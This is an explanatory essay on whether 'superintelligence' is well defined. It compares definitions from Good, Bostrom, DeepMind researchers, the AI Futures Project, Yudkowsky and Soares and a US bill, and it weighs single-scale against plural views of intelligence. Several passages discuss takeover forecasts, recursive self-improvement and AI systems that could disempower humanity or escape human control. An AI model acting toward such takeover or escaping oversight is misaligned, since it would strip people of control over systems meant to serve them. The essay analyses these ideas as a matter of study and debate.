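# Is superintelligence a coherent endpoint or an ill-defined extrapolation?

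## What superintelligence means and what is in dispute

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of intelligence far above the human level. Most writers use the word for machines, although a genetically enhanced person or a very well organised group of people could in principle qualify. Concern about it is nearly as old as the electronic computer. Wilks (2019) traces it to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that a machine able to think might think more intelligently than people do. Turing expected humans as a species to "feel greatly humbled" even if they could still cut the machine's power at the right moment.

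In his 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", the British mathematician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". History of Information, in *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, credits the paper with starting the line of thought now called the technological singularity. In a passage reproduced in organism.earth's collection of his quotations, Good argued that designing machines is one of those intellectual activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and that people would never need to invent anything again.

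Good's definition requires superiority in "all" intellectual activities, but an intelligence explosion depends on the ability to design machines. A machine that surpassed everyone at that alone might well set off an explosion without being ultraintelligent in Good's sense, whereas one that surpassed everyone at everything except engineering would not set one off.

The usual starting point today is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), which made the term famous. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This wording is looser than Good's. "Virtually all" allows a few exceptions, "humans" could mean average people or the best ones, and "greatly" has no number attached. Later authors have tightened each of these terms, in different directions. Bostrom's definition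 is still a much higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system at roughly the level of a typical human on most cognitive tasks.

In *Superintelligence*, a short answer to a magazine's annual question (not the later book of the same title), Bostrom (2009) explains why the possibility of superintelligence matters. He argues that humans dominate the Earth because of their brains, with little help from muscles or teeth. Every invention and theory had to pass through a human intellect first, so human brain power is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. On that view, a machine with much more brain power would lift the limit on nearly everything at once.

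### One quantity, with humans somewhere along it

People who reason this way assume, though not always explicitly, that a system's capability, generality and speed combine into a single quantity. Capability is how well the system performs a given kind of task, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it performs well. In this view, mice have little of the combined quantity, chimpanzees have more, and humans have more still, but nothing is special about the human level, so machines can pass it and keep going.

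Forecasts of a fast takeover by AI rely heavily on this picture. The best known, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) summarizes it as AI going from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. This happens through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. The result is a system that, as the technology news site DIGIT describes it, is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task. The step from "better at AI research" to "better at everything" needs almost no further argument if intelligence is one quantity, but if it is several, somebody has to argue for that step, either domain by domain or through some mechanism that carries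 skill from one domain to another.

The forecast has held up unevenly but well enough to take seriously. Lifland and Kokotajlo found in February 2026 that progress on its measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, and a preliminary update in July raised the figure to about 75%. METR, a research group that tests AI models, then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the current acceleration due to AI itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this would put the AI-driven speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" at some point in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows things down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have its AI researchers and no human ones than the world's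 best human researchers and no AI. This milestone concerns only one occupation, so it is much narrower than superintelligence.

As of December 2026, AI is strong enough to settle famous open problems in mathematics. In November, Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196*. The length of software task that the best systems complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need, has doubled every three to four months since 2024, according to METR figures that Williams (2026) cites in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. But progress is uneven. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the intelligence but is worse than its predecessor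 on many forms of usefulness, and still mostly uses Claude Opus 5.5. A single measure of capability doesn't quite capture this judgment, which rates intelligence and usefulness separately.

### The normal-technology view

In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the most influential attack on this picture, *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, and they expect AI to matter on that scale. But they reject treating AI as something like a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent. The essay describes present AI, predicts its foreseeable future, and recommends treating it as a tool that people can and should stay in control of. In their view, staying in control doesn't require drastic policies or scientific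 breakthroughs.

Narayanan and Kapoor's view centres on a causal chain in which researchers invent methods, firms turn the methods into products, people and organisations adopt the products, and institutions slowly reorganise around them. Each step has its own speed limit. Their model case is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central generating station, electric power hardly showed in the productivity statistics, because the large gains came only when owners redesigned whole factories around the production line. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to unfold over decades for similar reasons, even if progress in methods becomes arbitrarily fast.

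So the view does not depend on AI progress stalling, though readers often miss this. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), a follow-up published that September, Narayanan and Kapoor complained about people who had warmed to the thesis after a disappointing model release. They wrote that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. By that standard, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not refute their main thesis. They also explained that recursive self-improvement had hardly figured in the original essay because many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

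Narayanan (2026) has since made the position conditional. *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference in July, defends the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity arrives, and names recursive self-improvement as a possible source of one. This is more guarded than the guide's statement, and it brings the two camps closer to disagreeing about something observable. Narayanan still doubts that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, and ended the talk with a vision of human and AI "co-superintelligence".

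### Incoherent, impossible or unimportant

Narayanan and Kapoor make more than one objection to superintelligence itself, and the objections are easily confused. In the essay, they call superintelligent AI "incoherent as usually conceptualized", arguing that intelligence, especially as a comparison between species, is not well defined and cannot be measured on a one-dimensional scale. In the guide, they call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined".

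A notion is incoherent if it doesn't describe anything definite enough to exist or fail to exist. "A place north of the North Pole" is incoherent, and we can tell this from the phrase alone, without searching for such a place. A perpetual motion machine is coherent but impossible, and physicists can rule it out because they understand what it would be. Evidence can't rescue an incoherent notion, which needs a better definition. Evidence or a proof can settle a claim of impossibility, because the thing said to be impossible is already defined.

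Nobody can therefore consistently press both charges against the same definition. The guide's phrase "depending on how it is defined" avoids this inconsistency by implying that some definitions fail in one way and some in the other. Critics must then say which definition fails in which way, and Narayanan and Kapoor only partly do so in their essay. Their objection to one-dimensional scales is a charge of incoherence. They also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading people to act against their own interest. This prediction makes sense only if "outperform" has a clear meaning for those tasks. They must therefore accept comparisons on individual tasks, and their objection is to combining the tasks into one scale.

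Another objection is that the question does not matter, even if the concept of superintelligence is coherent and something might one day fit it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they call it "irrelevant" whether those capabilities are humanlike or superhuman. They focus on power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment, and they think people can keep capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of it.

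*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project forecasters behind *AI 2027*, describes its opponents as treating superintelligence as "somewhere between meaningless and impossible", and answers the two charges separately. Against "meaningless", it borrows from a 2017 joke paper by Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the standard objections to superintelligence to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Size has many dimensions, so it may be unclear whether a snake 40 feet long and 6 inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet clearly is. Likewise, there may be no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was smarter than a tree shrew. Against "impossible", it argues that some tasks surely have a ceiling, but that nobody has given a reason to put it at the human level.

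The joke shows that a concept can be too vague to settle close cases and still be clear in extreme ones, so the fact that intelligence has many dimensions does not by itself make superintelligence incoherent. But a jumbo jet is an easy case because it is longer, taller, heavier and more voluminous than any person, so the choice of measure makes no difference. AI in 2026 is not ahead of people on every measure. The analogy helps only with a future system that is ahead on all of them, or on so nearly all that the exceptions don't matter. Whether anyone can build such a system is a separate question from what "superintelligence" means.

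*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a GreaterWrong forum post, responds to the charge that intelligence is unimportant. It concedes that the most powerful people are seldom the cleverest, but points out that they hire clever people. Intelligence would then be necessary for power but not sufficient. This claim is weaker than Bostrom's about brains and human dominance, and probably easier to defend.

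### Four questions

The dispute involves at least four questions, and much of the confusion comes from people answering one and thinking they have answered another.

- **Does the word pick anything out?** Somebody has to be able to say, of a given system, whether it would count as a superintelligence, or at least what would decide the matter.
- **Is there a scale on which "far past humans" has a meaning?** A definition can sort the clear cases and still give no sense to "twice as intelligent" or "as far above us as we are above mice".
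- **Could anything get there?** Here the limits of physics, computing power and data come in, and so does the plain unpredictability of some of the things one might want to predict.
- **Would getting there bring power?** A system might be far better than people at thinking and still have to wait for laboratories, permits, factories and other people's consent.

A drug researcher might find Bostrom's definition clear enough, see no difficulty in the idea of a machine far beyond humans at virtually all mental work, and expect one within ten years. The same researcher might still think that new medicines will arrive only a little sooner as a result, because clinical trials have to wait for patients to get better or worse.

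Real positions are mixed in much the same way. Williams defends "responsible AI scepticism", which accepts that machines could in principle replicate whatever underlies human abilities but doubts the speed and scale of the change that enthusiasts expect. He thinks the best sceptical arguments show at most that superintelligence would be more uneven, less powerful and slower to change the world than enthusiasts believe, not that enthusiasts are wrong about the direction. Narayanan and Kapoor reject a single scale of intelligence, yet spend much of their essay on how to keep increasingly capable systems under control. These views are compatible because a system can be dangerous without having a place on any general scale of intelligence. A system that was far better than people at breaking into computers but mediocre at everything else would not meet Bostrom's definition, yet it could still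 do a great deal of harm.

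## Definitions of superintelligence tested on hard cases

Anyone who calls a machine superintelligent must specify which tasks it is better at, whom it is better than, and by how much. Bostrom's definition leaves all three vague, and small differences in how later authors specify them matter a lot.

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes the same demand mathematically. A claim of general intelligence must specify a family of tasks, how often each task occurs, how performance is scored, and what computing power, time and tools are available. Without these, the claim is "not false but undefined". The word "human" doesn't specify them, since people differ enormously in ability, schooling and equipment. Majumdar writes about AGI, but a claim that a system far exceeds humans needs at least as much detail as a claim that it equals them.

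### A research field with 2010 technology

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, sets a very high bar for artificial superintelligence (ASI). On virtually all tasks of human interest and activity, the system must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years. A group that size is roughly a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. The system must also finish sooner, "say by a factor of 10 or more", which means within a year.

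The experts are also limited to the technology and textbooks of 2010. Some such date is necessary, even if this one looks arbitrary, because people become more capable as their tools improve, so a standard based on human performance keeps rising. In the extreme case, humans could match any machine at any task by first building a superintelligence and then giving it the task, and nothing would ever count as better than humans. A group limited to 2010 technology can't do that, even with ten years to try. Genewein and colleagues also considered defining superintelligence as the point at which human help no longer improves the system's results, but decided against it.

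Real organisations keep improving, so a bar set at a fixed date falls a little further behind them each year. A system that cleared it in 2040 might be much less capable than the companies of that year.

### Percentiles and gaps

"Levels of AGI", published in 2023 by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, classifies AI systems by performance and generality. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarise the levels in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, a Competent system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert one at the 90th and a Virtuoso at the 99th, while a Superhuman system, at Level 5, outperforms everyone. The "general" category covers a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

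Superintelligence is the cell in the grid for general systems at Level 5. A system is therefore compared with every individual human, one task at a time, and would qualify even if it beat the world's best only slightly. The copy of the grid in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) places AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, at Level 5 on the narrow side and marks superintelligence "not yet achieved". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme treats generality as all or nothing, and they propose five degrees of breadth instead. Their objection matters for any system that does brilliantly on half of all tasks and badly on the rest, because it fits neither the narrow nor the general column.

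The most serious attempt to put a number on "greatly" is the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It requires the gap between a superintelligence and the best humans to be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. An earlier version of the definition, in Kokotajlo and Lifland's *Takeoff Forecast* (2025), used "every cognitive task" instead of virtually all.

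Measuring "twice the gap" requires a scale for skill. The AI Futures Project forecasters imagine drawing people endlessly from whatever process produced the actual professionals (from parallel Earths, say), finding the AI's percentile among them, and converting that percentile into standard deviations on a bell curve. If the best researcher at a company is three standard deviations above the median, as about one person in 740 is, the AI would have to be six further up, at nine. About one person in nine quintillion would be that good, so Earth would need roughly a billion times its present population to produce one. The median professional is also hypothetical, defined as the typical person who would result if everyone who took the SATs, the American college admission tests, had trained for the job.

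In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland measured the gap between the median and the best AI researcher in doublings of the value of their labour. If the best researcher is worth eight median ones, the gap is three doublings, and the AI must be six doublings above the best researcher, or worth 64 of them. Nine standard deviations and 64 times the value could be very different levels of skill, and nobody knows which is higher.

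### Definitions that start from the danger

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, define intelligence by two kinds of work, prediction (anticipating what will happen) and steering (bringing about a chosen outcome). They define a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every prediction or steering problem. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to the book, they compare the word "intelligence" with "engine". A rocket engine and a hamster wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but both turn another form of energy into motion.

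Prediction is easier to measure than steering. Suppose a forecaster thinks rain is 80% likely. If the score were simply the probability given to whatever happened, claiming 100% would earn 0.8 on average and an honest 80% only 0.68, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating. If the score is instead the logarithm of that probability, the forecaster does best on average by reporting 80%, and the total is the same whether two questions are scored separately or as one combined question. Steering has no such universal score because success depends on the system's goal. For example, two equally skilled generals on opposite sides of a war want opposite outcomes.

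Definitions of superintelligence vary in whom the AI must surpass. A review in Lawfare quotes Yudkowsky and Soares on an AI "smarter than humanity collectively", which is a much higher standard than being smarter than any one person.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that this definition of intelligence merges understanding with acting and so assumes its conclusion. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict commute times but can't clear the traffic. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that understanding and acting are hard to separate, because predicting well often requires planning and running experiments, which already involve steering. The objection seems half right. A definition can't make anything dangerous, since a superb forecaster that never acts isn't a superintelligence in their sense, and whether anyone will build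 one that also acts is still an open question. But the book's argument needs systems that act, and a reader who expects superintelligence because AI forecasts keep improving hasn't yet accepted that those systems are coming.

*The Problem*, an essay about extreme danger from AI, uses a still broader definition, in which superintelligence substantially surpasses humans in "all capacities, including economic, scientific, and military ones". Because this includes military capacity, superintelligence would bring power by definition, and the only question left is whether it will exist.

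Some people worried about AI takeover no longer use "superintelligence" alone for what they fear, because others had started to apply it to systems that are merely very good at some coding tasks. They propose "overwhelming superintelligence" for an AI overwhelmingly smarter than humanity as a whole. A "moderate" superintelligence would be smarter than any person but might stay under control. They argue that popular words change meaning, and that a clunky phrase is more likely to keep its meaning because nobody wants to use it casually. Critics answered that Bostrom's "superintelligence" already meant the overwhelming kind and was worth defending. They also pointed out that whether an AI overwhelms people depends partly on people's defences, so an only moderately clever system could overwhelm a careless world.

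One bill in the US Congress sets a lower bar. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their September 2026 bill, counts as superintelligence any AI system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to that point. The definition requires a "broad range" rather than "virtually all", doesn't specify which humans, and includes systems that only match them. It also includes any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, however narrow its other skills. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), the purpose is to stop companies from building "machines humans cannot control". A low bar suits that purpose, since a ban that applied only once such a machine existed would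 come too late. But the bill would also ban, as superintelligence, much of what other people call AGI. Another bill in the same Congress, S. 2938, requires long-term autonomous operation and "superhuman cognitive performance", according to Congress Docket's summary.

### Five hard cases

Five cases test the definitions of superintelligence. A pocket calculator is far better than any human at one task, and AlphaFold is far better at a much harder one. A large corporation does things that no individual could. The last two cases are imagined AIs. One matches leading experts in every field but surpasses them in none, and the other proves major theorems but fails at simple errands such as rebooking a train ticket. Whether each case counts as superintelligence follows from the wording of each definition.

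| Definition | Calculator | AlphaFold | Large corporation | Expert in every field, above it in none | Proves theorems, fails errands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genewein and colleagues | No | No | No; it resembles the comparator | No; between AGI and ASI | No |
| Levels of AGI | No; not AI | No; Level 5 but narrow | No; beats individuals only at large jobs | No; Level 3 or 4 | No |
| AI Futures Project | No | No | No | No; an earlier milestone | No |
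| Yudkowsky and Soares | No | No | No | Depends on the reading | No |
| Overwhelming superintelligence | No | No | No | No, unless many copies add up to it | No |
| Sanders and Casar | No | No | No; not an AI system | Yes | Yes, if it does well in enough other fields |

Every definition requires some breadth, which excludes the calculator and AlphaFold. The corporation is a harder case. It isn't artificial in the relevant sense, but if we set that aside, whether it qualifies depends on the comparator. Boeing can design an airliner, which no individual can, but at chess or poetry it is only as good as the best person it can hire. It is therefore superhuman at some tasks compared with one person, but not compared with tens of thousands of coordinated experts, since that is roughly what a corporation is. Without the word "artificial", Sanders and Casar's definition would include any large employer,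 because a large employer can match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

Definitions of superintelligence disagree about an AI that only equals the best expert in every field, partly because the phrase "better than any human at almost every task" is ambiguous. It can mean that on almost every task the system beats everyone, including whoever is best at that task. The AI fails on this stricter reading, since it never beats the best cardiologist at cardiology, for example. The phrase can also mean that, whichever human you pick, the system beats that human on almost every task. The AI passes easily on this looser reading, because the best cardiologist is probably bad at contract law, bridge design and Portuguese. Yudkowsky and Soares presumably intend the stricter reading, given how much danger they see, but their wording, like Bostrom's, allows both.

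Other writers have separate names for an expert-level system. The AI Futures Project calls it a "Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI" and treats it as a milestone on the way to superintelligence. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* would class it as "expert-competitive", a grade below even AGI. It uses "AGI" for what large collections of top experts could do together, and superintelligence starts beyond that. Genewein and colleagues grant that an expert-level system would "arguably" be a form of superintelligence, but not the form they mean. However, they count a collective of millions of instances as a single system, so a hundred thousand well-coordinated expert-level copies running at ten times human speed might meet their definition, even though no copy is better than an expert.

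The theorem-proving half of the theorem-prover case already exists. Genewein and colleagues list an AI-built proof about the forced Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics among the feats of current systems. They also expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks from the start. Whether the theorem prover counts as superintelligent therefore depends on how much weight its failure at errands gets. Errands are a tiny share of all kinds of mental task, so "virtually all" might allow them as exceptions, but they take up a large share of the working day. The AI Futures Project counts by jobs, and since nearly every office job involves booking things and chasing replies, a system that can't do these would fail at nearly all office jobs.

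### Vague borders and opposite verdicts

The lack of a sharp line between very capable AI and superintelligence doesn't make the word "superintelligence" meaningless. A word can be unclear in close cases and still clear in extreme ones, just as a jumbo jet is clearly large even though "large" has no exact cutoff. Genewein and colleagues rely on this when they say they don't need an exact threshold as long as the difference between AGI and ASI is large. They treat intelligence as a continuum, with the universal intelligence measure (an average score over all computable tasks) as their model.

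Majumdar proves that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can make a system no longer count as generally intelligent. If "small" refers to how much weight shifts between tasks, this can happen only to a system already close to the threshold, where one would expect problems. Moving 1% of the weight changes the share of tasks that a system passes by at most one percentage point.

A system that is an expert in every field isn't a borderline case under any of the definitions. It clearly meets Sanders and Casar's definition and clearly falls short of the AI Futures Project's. This conflict is less like a dispute over where a vague term stops applying than like a case of one word having two meanings, as "football" does in America and England.

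How much the distance between "match" and "far exceed" matters for forecasts depends on whether the forecaster expects AI research to accelerate itself. Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that human researchers without AI help would need 19 years to get from an AI that equals the best AI researcher to one that is vastly better, with an 80% interval from 2.3 to 380 years. With AIs doing the research, they expected it to take about four months.

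Survey evidence for the effect is hard to interpret, though it looks direct. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for AGI was 2047 when defined as machines that outperform humans "in every possible task" and 2116 when defined as machines able to take over all occupations. But a machine that outperforms people at every possible task should also be able to do every job, so the meaning of the words can't explain the 69-year gap. More likely, many respondents hadn't thought the questions through.

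Narayanan and Kapoor's charge of incoherence is therefore fair against someone who announces "superintelligence by 2030" without saying which tasks it covers, what it is compared with, or by how much it must do better. The charge is much weaker against the individual definitions, most of which give a clear answer on most of the cases.

### Which definitions anyone could test

Percentile definitions are the most practical. For the lower levels of the Levels of AGI grid, a tester can recruit skilled adults, give them and the system the same tasks, and compare the results. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) similarly compares systems with a "well-educated adult". Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, describes how *A Definition of AGI* measures abilities such as reasoning, working memory and reading separately, so that strength in one can't hide a serious weakness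 in another. Level 5 of the grid is harder to test because the system must beat the best person alive, and outside chess and a few other contests nobody knows who that is.

Chojecki's own scale combines ten components by a geometric mean (the tenth root of their product), which gives uneven systems a lower score than an ordinary average would. If a system scores a perfect 1 on nine equally weighted components and 0.01 on the tenth, the ordinary average is 0.90 but the geometric mean is 0.63. However, Chojecki addresses superintelligence through a theorem, which states that a system that improves itself fast enough will eventually become superintelligent. A tester could measure the rate of improvement today, but would have to assume that it continued.

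The AI Futures Project describes a trial in which a system, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, should be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. An evaluator could sample these jobs and have employers judge the work without knowing who did it. This would work for the expert-level milestone. For superintelligence, the evaluator would also have to check the doubled gap, and no real person's ability is rare enough to serve as a reference point.

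Testing Genewein and colleagues' definition directly is impractical because it would mean confining tens of thousands of experts for ten years with 2010 technology. As a historical substitute, a laboratory could train a system only on material from before 2010, give it a problem that a whole field then worked on until 2020, and see whether it does better in a year. A rougher test is whether AI can solve problems that a field failed to solve over decades. AI has already passed this test in parts of mathematics, but virtually all other domains would still need testing.

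Under Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, evaluators can test prediction on real forecasting questions, and steering on any task where they can set a goal and keep score. Nobody can safely run the whole test for "overwhelming" superintelligence, or for the ability to disempower humanity, a criterion in Sanders and Casar's bill, because that would mean letting the system try. Evaluators can only test parts of either ability in closed environments.

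Lawyers and investors tend to define advanced AI by things they can count. S. 2938 defines an "advanced" AI system as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites reporting that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to treat AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. An accountant could verify that figure, but a company could also earn that much from a fairly limited product that sells widely.

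Majumdar also proves that no computable procedure can correctly determine, for every system, whether it has general intelligence. Tests can still be informative despite this limit. By the same kind of theorem, no program can decide for every other program whether it will ever crash, yet engineers learn a great deal about software by running it on samples of the work it is for.

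## Whether intelligence can be put on a single scale

People who treat intelligence as one quantity often picture it as a line that runs from mice to humans and continues well past Einstein. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* describes a version in which everyone from the village idiot to the supergenius fits into a narrow band, so an AI still below the band could jump far above it before people knew what had happened.

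A single scale of intelligence ranks minds and also represents how far apart they are. Critics mostly dispute the ranking, but the distances are harder to defend.

### The case against the line

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor redraw this picture to reject it. They have general doubts about measuring intelligence across species. They also argue that human intelligence "cannot be coherently placed on a spectrum" because people use tools and absorb other intelligences, including AI, into their own, so a person's place on the line would move with every new tool.

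In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, calls intelligence a subjective judgment, like beauty or virtue. Kaplan cites the psychologist Howard Gardner's theory that people have several separate intelligences, such as linguistic, spatial and musical ones, and concludes that comparing machines with people is "a fool's errand". One reader replied by asking whether Kaplan denied that AI was getting better at programming, writing and mathematics. The question is fair, because many comparisons between machines and people, such as which of them wins at chess, are objective even if intelligence is as subjective as beauty.

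Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make the argument more carefully in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. By general intelligence they mean the ability to use information to reach many different kinds of goal in many different environments. There are very many possible goals and environments, and a system can be good with some and hopeless with others. Anyone who wants a single number has to divide mental work into types of task, decide how much each type counts, score the system on each type and combine the scores. They argue that every one of these decisions is arbitrary, so if one scoring model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will give it a very different score.

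A single ability underlying all the others would solve this problem, because testers could try to measure that ability directly. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that it exists. Picking out the objects in a cluttered room takes very sophisticated processing, for example, but it isn't obvious that this belongs with solving verbal puzzles. Leaving vision out would exclude a large part of what human minds do. IQ tests don't settle the matter either, since language models already score above the human average on them and hardly anyone infers that those models can do whatever an average person can. At best, IQ scores go along with wider abilities in one species. (How far different abilities rise and fall together in AI systems is an empirical question.)

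Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the usual human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence". They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman ability at some tasks with errors that few humans would make, sometimes within a single field. One of their examples is that researchers can make a program that labels pictures give an absurd label by altering the picture in ways people can't see. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that these programs, called image classifiers, were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see, although critics had taken the errors as proof that classifiers understand nothing. Humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence. A bizarre mistake is therefore weak evidence about a system's overall ability, as is a high IQ score.

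This argument should worry some believers in superintelligence as well as some sceptics. Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the work of the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns that AI may never go through a humanlike stage. Anyone waiting for humanlike AI as a sign that superhuman AI is coming could miss its arrival.

They also predict that AI with an uneven mix of abilities is much more likely than AI that outperforms people at virtually everything, because humans will probably keep some advantages for as long as human and machine minds are built differently. This prediction doesn't follow from the absence of a single scale, and the reason they give for it is weak. Differences in design explain why two systems have different strengths, but not why the machine should remain worse than people at anything. Calculators, for example, multiply quite differently from people, and people are no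 longer better at any multiplication.

### Are humans general?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, dispute the use of human intelligence as a point on the scale. They argue that humans seem general only because humans chose the tasks used to judge generality. Evolution made humans very good at moving around, recognising things and planning, and fairly bad at much else. They say that Magnus Carlsen is not objectively good at chess, only much less bad than other humans, and that a program that plays far better than he does is not particularly hard to write.

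Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence (the ability to act well in every computable environment). They argue that a human brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Each side seems right about the brain it describes, but Hassabis and Musk are mostly describing an idealised brain, and Goldfeder and colleagues an actual one.

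Neither answer makes superintelligence less likely. If humans are narrow specialists, then beating them at everything they do is a smaller achievement than it sounds. The chess example is not reassuring either, because it shows that the best human can be far below the best possible performance.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose to replace AGI as the goal of AI research with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". A system with this kind of intelligence can adapt to exceed humans at any task they can do, and to do useful tasks they can't. They measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills. They expect specialised systems to outperform general ones, because a fixed amount of energy spread over an unlimited number of tasks leaves almost nothing for each. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no single learning method is best for every problem. But the theorem covers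 all possible problems, including those with no pattern to learn. Many real tasks have a common structure, and Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several such tasks together can help.

Learning speed can be measured in hours for any skill, but it doesn't solve the problem of combining scores, because the same system can learn one thing quickly and another slowly. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program, took a few hours to get better at chess than any human, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took over two decades to develop. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, as the AI Futures Project notes, but almost none ever become grandmasters. Even for chess alone, learning speed depends on whether it is measured in hours or games, because AlphaZero played tens of millions of games in those few hours. Anyone who wants one overall learning speed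 must still decide how much each task matters, and Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave open how to determine which tasks have "utility".

Their goal is also closer to superintelligence than the dispute over words suggests. Given time to study, a system that could quickly learn to beat humans at anything humans do would come very close to meeting Bostrom's definition.

Some critics reject the comparisons themselves. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, distinguish "realists", who believe in one universal capacity that different systems have to different degrees, from "pluralists", who believe in many capacities that nobody can rank against each other. Pluralists have a good example in desert ants, which find their way home by keeping track of the distances and directions they have walked. This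 method works very well on featureless sand but would work terribly in a forest. A realist would say that ants and people solve the same problem, planning a route, in different ways. A committed pluralist denies that it is the same problem, because "planning a route" is a human description of what the ant does.

Full pluralism has a serious drawback, as Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If the only test of a mind is how well it copes with its own surroundings, every surviving species passes, and the word "intelligent" no longer distinguishes anything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't go this far. They accept that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". This concession is important because it means a comparison can be sound without a single correct metric, as long as all the reasonable metrics agree.

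### Larger than a human

In *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, a joke paper dated April 1, Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) parody arguments that machines can't surpass human intelligence by offering seven proofs that no machine could ever be larger than a person. In one, they ask whether "human-level largeness" refers to height, volume, weight or perhaps "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height". Since there are infinitely many such measures, they conclude that any future machine will be larger than people on some and smaller on others.

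Two more of the proofs resemble claims that Narayanan and Kapoor made eight years later. Garfinkel and colleagues argue that humans already have "universal largeness", because they can stand on chairs or on each other's shoulders, and have reached heights of 12 metres this way. They also point out that no machine could be larger than the same machine and a human together. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI is not, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people who are using AI. In a footnote, Garfinkel and colleagues grant that some machines, such as lamp posts, already exceed humans in "narrow dimensions".

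Scott Alexander, one of the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, adds some harder cases by asking whether a hot-air balloon has negative size if we go by weight, and whether a black hole is large if it has the mass of a planet but is a millimetre across. He thinks such puzzles matter only in close cases, not in comparisons like that between Mozart and a tree shrew. *AI is Not Normal Technology* similarly argues that people can be smarter than mice even if intelligence has many dimensions.

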